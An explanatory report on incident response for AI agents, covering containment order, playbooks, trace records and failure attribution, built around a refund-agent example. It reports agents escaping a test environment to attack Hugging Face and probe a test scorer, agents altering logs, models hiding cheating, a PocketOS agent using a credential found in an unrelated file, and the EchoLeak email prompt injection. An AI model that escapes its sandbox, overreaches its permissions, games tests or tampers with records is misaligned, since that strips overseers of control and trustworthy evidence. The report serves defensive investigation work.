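One workable rule is to make agents easy to pause and hard to restart. Any engineer on call may pause any agent but must tell its owner at once. Only the owner may restart it, and only with the commander's agreement. The rule favors pausing because a needless pause usually does less harm than a late one. If an agent issues refunds, for example, pausing it needlessly delays some of them by an hour, but pausing it too late may send out money that the company never recovers. A sudden stop could still do damage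 if an agent is, for instance, halfway through moving customer records between databases. The owners of such agents should write down in advance how to stop them safely.

Many companies have not prepared even for ordinary incidents. Japan AISI cites a 2024 survey published by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, in which few small and medium-sized firms had emergency procedures for security incidents of any kind.

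### Containment, in order

Containment works best as a fixed sequence that responders don't have to invent under pressure:

1. **Pause the run.** The harness stops passing on the agent's tool calls but keeps the process alive. This comes first because an agent may build on its own mistake. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen it with further actions. Responders should also freeze any queue of waiting requests, or calls that the agent has already submitted will still go through.
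2. **Save its state.** Before any restart, responders copy the conversation, the agent's memory and the documents it retrieved, and note the versions of the model and prompts.
3. **Revoke its credentials.** A pause depends on the harness, which may be part of the fault. Revoking credentials works from outside. It should cover every credential the agent could reach, since the PocketOS agent used one it had found in an unrelated file.
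4. **Block the tool.** If the payment tool accepts the same refund twice, any other agent could trigger the same failure. The platform team can switch off refunds and leave order lookups running.
5. **Quarantine stored memory.** Some agents save notes for later runs. If the refund agent had saved "after a timeout, resend the batch", the next run would start with that advice. Moving the note aside, rather than deleting it, keeps it as evidence.
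6. **Find sibling agents.** Other agents may share the same model version, tool, prompt or memory. A company with an agent inventory, which lists its running agents with their owners, models, tools and permissions, can search for them. A company without one has to ask around.

The guidance conflicts on the order of the second and third steps. CoSAI recommends copying the evidence before containment begins. Dehghantanha lists revoking credentials, cutting off outbound network traffic and freezing queues before taking a snapshot. Pausing the agent first removes most of the conflict, because a paused agent does no further harm while responders copy the evidence. If the pause fails, or an outsider may hold the agent's credential, responders should revoke the credential immediately, even though they may lose some evidence.

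Revoking credentials is also practical only if each agent has its own. If 20 agents share a credential, revoking it to stop the refund agent also stops the other 19, and an engineer who knows this will hesitate to do it.

Stored memory is the hardest part to contain. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or instructions. They argue that blocking a harmful action does not repair its cause, because the agent may already have copied the note that led to it into a summary or a standing procedure. Recovery is harder to prove than an attack because it has to hold everywhere the note might resurface, whereas an attack only has to succeed once. They found little evidence on how to repair such copies, or on whether repairs last once the agent starts learning again. A team that cleans an agent's memory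 should therefore keep checking later runs for the same behaviour.

### How much should responders switch off?

Stopping too much is also a failure, because a company that shuts down every agent after each incident will soon be reluctant to declare incidents. This concern is central to Japan AISI's AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), a framework that rates an AI system on observability and controllability. Observability is how well responders can see the system's decisions, internal state and data flows while it runs. Controllability is how precisely they can limit what it does. Without controllability, responders can't act on a fault they see. If they can intervene but can't see the cause, they tend to shut down far more than necessary.

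For agents, AI-IRS treats each outside service, software module and memory write as something responders can switch off separately. It also proposes a control channel with higher privileges that keeps working when the agent malfunctions. In the longer term, Japan AISI imagines another AI system, "AI as an Incident Judge", that would work out the cause from records of the system's components and choose the narrowest measure that contains the incident.

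AI-IRS is a design concept that Japan AISI supports with invented scenarios, not tests. Its preferred approach, narrow containment, makes sense once responders know the cause of a failure, but they usually don't in the first minutes. A narrow block in the wrong place leaves the real fault running, so it is safer to stop the whole agent first and restore its functions one at a time.

### What do the published playbooks cover?

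A playbook is a prepared set of steps for one type of incident. CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks, written in CACAO, a standard format that lets software read the steps and carry out some of them. One covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It starts with a scan of user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration. If the scan finds an injection in a user message, the next step is to suspend the user's session. If the injection is in a document, the document is filtered, and if it is in the configuration, the agent is taken offline. In each case, the playbook then alerts the security team and logs the incident.

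The other five deal with poisoned training data, two kinds of attack on an agent's memory, tampering with the labels that a search system relies on, and stolen cloud credentials. In the training data playbook, a dataset is scanned and a person reviews the scores, but there is no containment step, so the announcement's description of the playbooks as "immediately usable" (CoSAI, 2025) is too generous for this one.

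A bigger gap is that all six samples cover only attacks. CoSAI's list of incident types includes "rogue agentic AI", such as an agent that closes a curtain because someone said thanks, but none of the samples deals with it. In the refund case, a team following the prompt injection playbook would check for an injection, find none, and reach the end of the playbook. A playbook for an agent's own mistakes needs to start with different questions, such as whether the agent is still acting and what it has changed so far.

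### Recovery

After containment, responders sort the agent's actions by how reversible they are. Responders can change a renamed file back, but they can't recall an email or make someone forget a customer's private details. They can reverse a deletion only while a copy exists. Teams should do this sorting before they deploy an agent, since it also shows which actions need a person's approval.

Delaying deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours, gives a team time to undo it. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. If an agent deletes data on a Friday afternoon, 48 hours run out on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to end the delay early. Payments and emails can also wait ten minutes in an outgoing queue, though this makes the service slower.

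When nobody can undo an action, the company can take a compensating action, which offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state. It could ask the 12 customers to return the extra money, deduct it from their next orders, or write it off. The correction can go wrong in the same way as the original. If the tool times out while deducting money and someone resends the batch, some customers will pay twice. Dehghantanha recommends making cleanup idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. One way is to give each correction a unique number and have the tool reject any number it has already processed. Responders should also take the list of customers from the ledger, because the agent's own record may be wrong.

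CoSAI advises bringing a system back in phases, with extra monitoring and agreed criteria for success. In Microsoft's example, the commander can close an incident once service has been normal for 30 minutes. That is long enough to confirm that an outage is over, but too short to confirm that a rare agent failure has been fixed. At 100,000 runs a day, about 2,080 take place in half an hour. If an unrepaired fault harms 20 runs in 100,000, there is a 66% chance that none of those 2,080 will be harmed. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run, the team would have to watch about 15,000 runs, which would take more than three and a half hours even if the monitor caught every harmful run.

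### Can an agent handle its own incident?

An agent's run can end before anyone looks at it, so some of the response may have to be automatic. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built and tested software that has the agent itself detect an incident, clean up after it and prevent a repeat. They describe it as the first incident response framework for agents.

People write AIR's rules in ordinary English. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes the harm, and a remediation that lists the steps to take in response. In the refund case, the trigger could be the payment tool, the check "an order has more than one refund", and the remediation "cancel any refunds still pending and notify the payments team".

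After each tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool. The agent's own model then inspects the system's current state and decides whether the harm has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the remediation and AIR ends the task. The agent also writes a new rule based on what happened. In later runs, AIR checks the agent's plans against that rule and blocks any that match before the agent calls a tool.

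Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one carried out tasks in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The researchers gave them risky tasks from existing test sets, counted the runs that caused an incident, and judged the results by hand. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Cleaned up | Repeat prevented |
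|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 where cleanup was possible | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's cleanup record is less impressive than it looks because the other 445 incidents fell into categories that the researchers considered irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online. Detection was also weaker for some faults in the code the agent wrote, with only 19 of 30 caught in one category. Xiao and colleagues say the code often lacked the intended bug, but runs without the bug should not have counted as incidents.

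Written cleanup instructions helped. When the agent had to work out its own cleanup without them, success fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. The new rules also prevented repeats. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Because the tasks were the same each time, this is weaker evidence of how well the rules would work on unfamiliar ones.

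The high detection rates apply to anticipated failures, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of each risk. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the code agent fell to 85%. Some of its rules also required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

AIR also made safe tasks take about 40% longer, and each check averaged between 7 and 12 seconds. Because the check runs after the tool call, the first bad payment would already have gone out.

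AIR's false alarm rate is still uncertain. It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 3.5%, and the test didn't include the code agent. Ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms, because the safe household tasks closely resembled dangerous ones (for example, microwaving a potato rather than a fork). But the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, so that part of the test probably included little normal work.

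AIR also relies on the agent's model to judge the agent's own actions. A model that misreads a timeout may also misread the check that follows it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing cases to a person when the model reports low confidence. That would not help with the refund agent, whose final message expressed no doubt. An ordinary program that counts the refunds in the ledger would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

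## What records are needed to reconstruct what an agent did?

After stopping the refund agent, responders can see from the ledger that it made 52 payments, but they don't yet know why. The harness may have cut out part of the payment tool's reply, the tool may have sent no useful reply, or the model may have misread a clear one. Each problem needs a different fix, and investigators can tell which one occurred only if someone set up the right records before the failure.

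### Matching records to possible causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework that links possible causes to the records that would test them. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's error. The framework has three categories:

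- System factors stay the same from one run to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular run, such as how the user worded the task, how the tools behaved and what information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misjudge what the input means, choose a poor course of action, or carry out a good one badly.

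Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" to describe the agent's output, without claiming that agents think as people do. In their example, a coding agent is adding payments to a website. If it misses an existing page and plans a duplicate, that is a failure of observation. If it leaves out recurring bills because it didn't take into account that subscribers pay monthly, that is a failure of understanding. Such errors come last in the chain, so an explanation also has to cover what led to them.

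To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and tool information. Activity logs contain every input and output of the model and of each part of the harness. System documentation covers versions, settings and changes. Tool information includes what a tool can do, the errors it returned, and its state before and after the agent used it. In the refund case, the records would work like this:

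| Possible explanation | Category | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness reduced the tool's reply to the word "timeout" | System | The harness's inputs and outputs, compared with the tool's own log |
| A recent edit removed an instruction to check the ledger | System | The change log for the system prompt |
| The tool had already paid 12 customers | Contextual | The tool's state before and after the call |
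| The model's output treated the timeout as proof that no payment had gone through | Cognitive | The text the model received, its reasoning and its next tool call |

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They couldn't tell from the public advisories whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's or had identified them as external and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. EchoLeak is the only case Ezell and colleagues work through in full, so it remains unproven that the framework finds causes investigators would otherwise miss.

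### What an attack adds

An attack raises further questions, such as who planted an instruction and which agent passed it on. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their main additions to the earlier framework are the agent's memory reads and writes, the chain of delegation behind a task, and the messages that agents send each other. The main fields are:

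| Subject | Fields | What they help investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | All messages between agent and user; all reasoning text | The path from request to harm |
| Data and memory | Everything the agent read or wrote; the source and version of outside data | Planted or outdated text, and later runs that reused it |
| Autonomy | What the design allowed; what the agent did at the time of the incident | Whether a person approved the harmful step |
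| Tools | Available tools and versions; exact calls, arguments and responses; actions on the operating system | Whether the tool was faulty or the agent used it wrongly |
| Identity and trust | The agent's identity; the delegation chain; authentication tokens; trust boundaries | Whose permissions the agent used, and who started the task |
| Other agents | The planned and actual arrangement of agents; their protocols and messages | An error or instruction that spread between agents |

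The fields for autonomy, tools and the arrangement of agents each record both how the system was designed and what happened in the run. A record of effective autonomy could help settle the argument over Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, because it would show whether anyone approved the deletion of the environment beforehand. The role's permissions show only that Kiro could delete it.

The identity fields would have helped at PocketOS, where the agent used a token from an unrelated file. But a trace should hold only a reference number for each token, because anyone who can read the trace could use a token stored in it.

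Records also need a useful level of detail. A browser agent's log may show only a click at a certain position on the page, while an investigator needs to know that the agent clicked "Approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap and consider it an open research problem. Their list of fields is preliminary and doesn't settle which should be compulsory. A company deciding what to store internally should probably record more fields rather than fewer, since it can drop a field later but can't recover one it never recorded.

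### How a trace fits together

Investigators also need to put these records in order and connect them. A trace does this with spans, which are timed records of single operations, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has its own identifier and the identifier of the whole trace. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. These parent links arrange the spans in a tree, with the span for the whole run at the top.

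Services have to pass the trace identifier to each other. When the harness calls the payment tool, it sends the identifiers of the trace and the current span with the request, and the tool copies them into its own spans. If the tool ignores them, its log still contains the payments, but investigators must match each payment to the run by time and amount. This is unreliable when 20 agents share the tool, and clocks on different machines may show different times.

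One common vocabulary for spans comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines formats for monitoring data. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for an agent's run has the name `invoke_agent`, followed by the agent's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses the operation and the model to name a model call, as in `chat gpt-4`. The refund run might produce the following trace, with invented names and times:

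| Span | Parent | Seconds | Name | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0–58 | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | Request to refund 40 late orders |
| 2 | 1 | 0–2 | `chat example-model` | Asks for the list of orders |
| 3 | 1 | 2–3 | `execute_tool list_orders` | Returns 40 order numbers |
| 4 | 1 | 3–6 | `chat example-model` | Asks for 40 refunds |
| 5 | 1 | 6–36 | `execute_tool issue_refunds` | Sends 40 order numbers; error: timeout |
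| 6 | 5 | 6–36 | Payment tool's own span | **12 payments completed, with their order numbers** |
| 7 | 1 | 36–39 | `chat example-model` | Receives "timeout"; asks for the same 40 refunds |
| 8 | 1 | 39–55 | `execute_tool issue_refunds` | Sends the same 40 order numbers; success |
| 9 | 8 | 39–55 | Payment tool's own span | 40 payments completed, with their order numbers |
| 10 | 1 | 55–58 | `chat example-model` | Reports "40 refunds complete" |

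The field in bold explains the double payment. Without it, the trace would contain one failed call and one successful call for 40 refunds, which matches the agent's report. The ledger would still list 52 payments, but nothing would connect the extra 12 to the first call. The harness can't supply this field because it stopped waiting before the tool responded, so the platform team has to record it in the tool.

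Investigators need other fields to work out why the agent sent the batch again. The order numbers in spans 5 and 8 show that both calls covered the same orders. The input to span 7 shows that the model received only the word "timeout", which suggests that the harness or the tool contributed to the repeat, as well as the model.

A company may not have that input, because OpenTelemetry makes message content and system instructions opt-in. It requires only the type of operation and the model's provider on every agent span. It requires other fields, such as the agent's version, only when they are available. A trace can therefore follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still leave out most of what this investigation needs.

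The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field and reworked how traces store chat history, partly because separate events for each message were hard to search. Later versions added details of tool calls, document retrieval and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that the material has moved to its own repository. In August 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, described that repository as still in development and advised companies to track which version they use.

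Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format by default, so two teams may store the same fact under different names. In an investigation that covers both teams, a search for one name would then miss the other team's runs. A platform team can avoid this by choosing one version for the shared harness and translating older traces into it.

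### Can investigators run it again?

A rerun is only informative if it uses the same components as the original. Teams make this possible through version pinning, which means fixing and recording the exact version of everything that shapes a run:

- For the model, they record the exact version, the temperature (how random its choices are) and the seed (a number that starts the random choices). OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied, since a request for `gpt-4` may get an answer from `gpt-4-0613`.
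- For the prompts and harness, they store the system prompt, the code version and a log of changes.
- For each tool, they record its version, the instructions the model received for using it, and its state before the call.
- For outside data and memory, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend a version number. If there isn't one, or the agent can edit the data, the company needs a full copy.

Records should also show which versions were running together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. Investigators who know only the latest change could miss a cause like that.

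Replaying the refund run with the real payment tool would pay the customers again. The harness can instead return the replies recorded in the original trace, as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If the replayed agent checks the ledger after the timeout, the trace has no reply for that request, because the original agent never checked. Investigators then need a copy of the ledger as it stood at that moment, or a simulated tool that can compute the reply.

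A replay may diverge from the original run even when the team keeps everything it controls the same. Using the same seed makes repeated results only "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry, and the provider may have withdrawn the original model. Divergence also becomes more likely as the number of model calls grows. If each call has a 98% chance of producing the same action as before, a replay of the refund run, which has four calls, would match the whole original run about 92% of the time (0.98 to the fourth power). A run with 50 calls would match about 36% of the time, and one with 100 calls about 13%.

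A replay is therefore evidence of how an agent tends to behave under certain conditions. If it disagrees with the trace, the trace is usually better evidence of what happened in the original run. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version. A company that uses an outside provider can't arrange this access alone.

### Reconstructing thousands of actions

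The refund trace has only ten spans. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies were left with far more records than people could read.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. A first attempt with commercial models failed because their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before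 an incident.

The company later published a fuller timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, in roughly 6,280 clusters. Investigators rebuilt the actions from agent logs recovered from an outside server, then matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The total includes only the actions they could recover.

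Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's view that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical, because thousands of failed attempts made the successful ones hard to find. At one minute per action, one person would need 293 hours to review them all, or more than seven working weeks. Reading one entry from each cluster would still take 105 hours.

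OpenAI had the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day review at OpenAI's premises by two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. Those entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files.

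The reviewers first checked whether the data was complete. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a wider, overlapping set of 1,196. The reviewers then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity itself.

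The transcripts also didn't give times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Timed spans, which record when each action starts and ends, would have made this unnecessary.

They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The review used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once did not make clear that an action was plainly deceptive. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which three people could only spot-check.

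Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis had another drawback, because the model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of it lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. The reviewers still think the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

The two investigations reached different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face described a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found that about 700 agents took part and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face's logs were good enough to find the weaknesses and replace the affected credentials, but counting the agents and understanding their aims required OpenAI's transcripts. METR's account of the motive is better supported, though it depends partly on a model's reading of the evidence.

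A company that uses a model to read traces can reduce these risks by choosing a different model from the one under investigation. It can also require the model to cite a span number for every finding, so that a person can check the original entry. To estimate how much the model misses, staff can test it on traces where they already know what happened.

### How far can investigators trust the record?

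A trace can include text that the model generated after the damage, such as the apologies from the PocketOS and Replit agents. This text can look like testimony, but it is not a record of why the damage happened. Investigators should keep such replies, label them as written after the events, and check each claim against the tools' records.

Reasoning text from the run itself is more useful, because the model produced it before acting. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent planned in its reasoning to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that stated reasoning doesn't always match the process behind an answer. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

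A stated plan is therefore good evidence of what the agent was doing if the next tool calls match it, but investigators can infer little from the lack of one. If the reasoning in span 7 included "the batch failed, so I will resend it", that would support the idea that the model misread the timeout, but it would not prove that a clearer error message would have prevented the second batch.

Even records of actions may be false. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs, and METR estimates that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the changes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it notes that more careful changes would have been harder to detect.

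The best protection is for the payment tool to keep its own separate log, using credentials that neither the agent nor the harness holds, in storage that accepts new entries but no edits. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. This exposes tampering, but it can't correct an entry that was wrong from the start.

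Investigators can then match every payment in the tool's log to a call in the agent's trace, and every successful call to a payment. This reveals the 12 extra payments whether the agent's record is incomplete or false, just as the ledger check reveals the double refunds.

A late copy is also less reliable. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board before then but could not rule it out.

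### How long should a company keep the records?

The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. "High-risk" is a legal category based on how a system may affect people's safety or rights. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that refunds late orders would probably fall outside the category anyway. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still be unable to explain an incident.

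Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, because an attacker can gradually plant misleading notes in an agent's memory, and the company may not notice until the earliest logs are gone.

Model providers often delete their copies much sooner. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the provider would store nothing by default. If an audit finds the double refunds after 90 days, the company will need its own copy of the model's inputs.

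Privacy is the main argument against keeping complete records. A full trace may contain customers' names, complaints and documents, and EU data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold. Stored traces are also a target for attackers. Ezell and colleagues therefore have the company keep complete logs for investigators and put redacted extracts, version numbers and a description of the tools in the incident report. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might cause an incident to make a company disclose confidential details in its report.

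Storage costs depend heavily on how a company saves the model's inputs, because the harness usually resends the whole conversation with every call. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens, the inputs total *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 100 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the final conversation has 200,000 tokens, but the inputs total about 10 million. Storing each piece of text once and having later spans refer to it reduces the volume about fiftyfold in this example.

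Companies often save money by keeping only a random sample of traces, but this works badly for rare failures. With 20 harmful runs a day, as in the monitoring example, a 1% sample would capture one about every five days. Many systems also decide whether to keep a trace when the run begins, before anyone knows how it will end. A better rule is to keep the trace of every run that can move money or delete data, and to sample the rest.

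Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that the company can extend for an investigation, with longer periods for riskier uses such as purchases and financial decisions. The company can also set different periods for different parts of a trace. It might keep full messages for 90 days with restricted access, and span times, versions, order numbers and payment records for a year or more. The records kept longer would be enough to show how the 12 customers received two refunds. They would contain no names, but order numbers still count as personal data if the company can link them to customers.

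## How is the step that caused the failure found?

A complete trace of the refund run contains every model call and payment, but it doesn't mark where the run went wrong. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step in a trajectory that led to the failure. The refund case has only one agent, so only the step has to be found. When several agents share a task, identifying the agent may also determine which team has to make the repair.

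### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers use different definitions of the step to look for, and these can give different answers for the same run.

Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs from May 2025, uses the earliest correctable error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe this as the earliest step whose correction alone would flip the outcome. To write it formally, let Ω equal 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Let *R*(*t*) be the run that results from correcting step *t* and continuing from there. The decisive step is then:

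*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(*R*(*t*)) = 1 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the point of no return, which is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If *C*(*t*) is the set of all complete runs that could still follow from the first *t* steps, the decisive step is:

*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(*c*) = 0 for every *c* in *C*(*t*) }

In the refund case, failure means some customers receive two refunds. At step 5, the agent proceeded as if the tool had paid nobody. If it had checked the ledger there, it would have found the 12 payments and sent only the other 28. The timeout at step 4 happened in the tool, and the agent's earlier steps contained no error, so step 5 is the earliest correctable error. After that error, the agent could still have avoided the failure by checking the ledger just before sending the batch. Once it resent all 40 refunds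 at step 6, nothing in the system would stop the extra payments, so step 6 is the point of no return.

The two answers suggest different fixes. A team that focuses on step 5 will try to prevent the false assumption, perhaps with an error message that states how many payments went through or an instruction to check the ledger after a timeout. A team that focuses on step 6 will try to block the resend, perhaps by having the payment tool reject any order it has already refunded. Blocking duplicates works whatever causes the resend, even an employee clicking twice. But it protects only the payment tool, and the same false assumption could lead the agent to ship a second parcel through a different tool. A company should eventually do both. If it has time for only one this week, blocking duplicates is safer because it doesn't depend on what the model produces.

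The definitions also differ on missed checks. Suppose a second agent has the job of approving repeat payments, and it approves this one. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the approver, because the run was recoverable until the approver missed the error, but the earliest correctable error would still be step 5.

The point of no return is hard to apply literally when the failure is a wrong answer. An agent could in principle correct its answer at any time before submitting it, so the formula would place almost every such failure at the last step. Chen and colleagues' annotators evidently didn't read it that way, since they placed most failures in two of the three systems near the start. The formula fits payments and deletions better because they can't be undone.

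A trace may not separate the two steps. In the refund trace, a single model call contains both the assumption and the request to resend, so an investigator who correctly identifies that call still has to choose between the fixes.

### How accurately can a language model find the step?

Finding the step by hand is slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to annotate failed runs, which averaged 33 steps. Each expert needed about 31 minutes per run. At that rate, one person would need more than ten hours to annotate each day's 20 harmful runs in the earlier monitoring example. Researchers have therefore tried giving the trace to a language model and asking it to name the agent and step that caused the failure.

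Who&When was the first large test of whether models can find the step that caused a failure. Experts labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and models then looked for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

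Those figures are now out of date. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on part of the same collection. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, assembled much longer failures, averaging 156 steps. The best results so far are:

| Test | Failed runs | Model reading the trace | Right agent | Right step |
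|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | Best of several | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, runs of about 9 steps | About 63 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, runs of about 29 steps | About 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and reruns | 220 | GPT-4o | 67% | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51% | 24% |

The rows in the table can't be ranked against each other because they use different runs, models and definitions. Still, newer models seem much better than the 2025 results imply, at least on short runs. The two samples from Zheng and colleagues are small (the sizes in the table are calculated from their percentages). On the longer runs, Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of 28 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The newer Opus 5 found one fewer, a difference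 too small to show which model is better.

The step that caused a failure is harder to find in long runs. With the same model, the five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tried found the right step in 30% to 36% of Who&When's runs, but in only 3% to 13% of the team's own longer runs. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the only reason. In one of the team's runs, a travel-planning agent recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the budget repeatedly and corrected a separate mistake in it, but they never fixed the room price. A model that reads this trace has to look past many sensible-looking checks to find the original error.

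Their own method reached 24% by comparing what each agent did with the instruction it had received, which helps separate a new error from an inherited one. It named the right agent 51% of the time, but always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would already score 40%.

The models' scores also depend on labels that people disagree about. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the remaining labels are probably reasonable. But a model that misses the labelled step may still have found one that a competent engineer would choose.

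Training a model specifically for attribution may help, but the evidence is mixed. *AgenTracer* describes a small trained model that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18%. Chen and colleagues could not match the reported numbers when they tried to reproduce this and three other published methods, none of which had runnable code available.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the best prompt found it in 14%. The comparison is uneven because only the classifier was trained on labelled failures. A company also can't use this method on a commercial model without access to its internals.

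### What does a full trace add?

Who&When's logs contain each agent's output, but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them from these logs.

To measure the effect, they collected 220 failures with complete traces from three agent systems, then removed parts of each trace and had GPT-4o look for the cause again. These results are for a version that could search the trace but not rerun anything:

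| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The inputs matter most for finding the step, which is a good reason to turn on the message recording that OpenTelemetry leaves optional.

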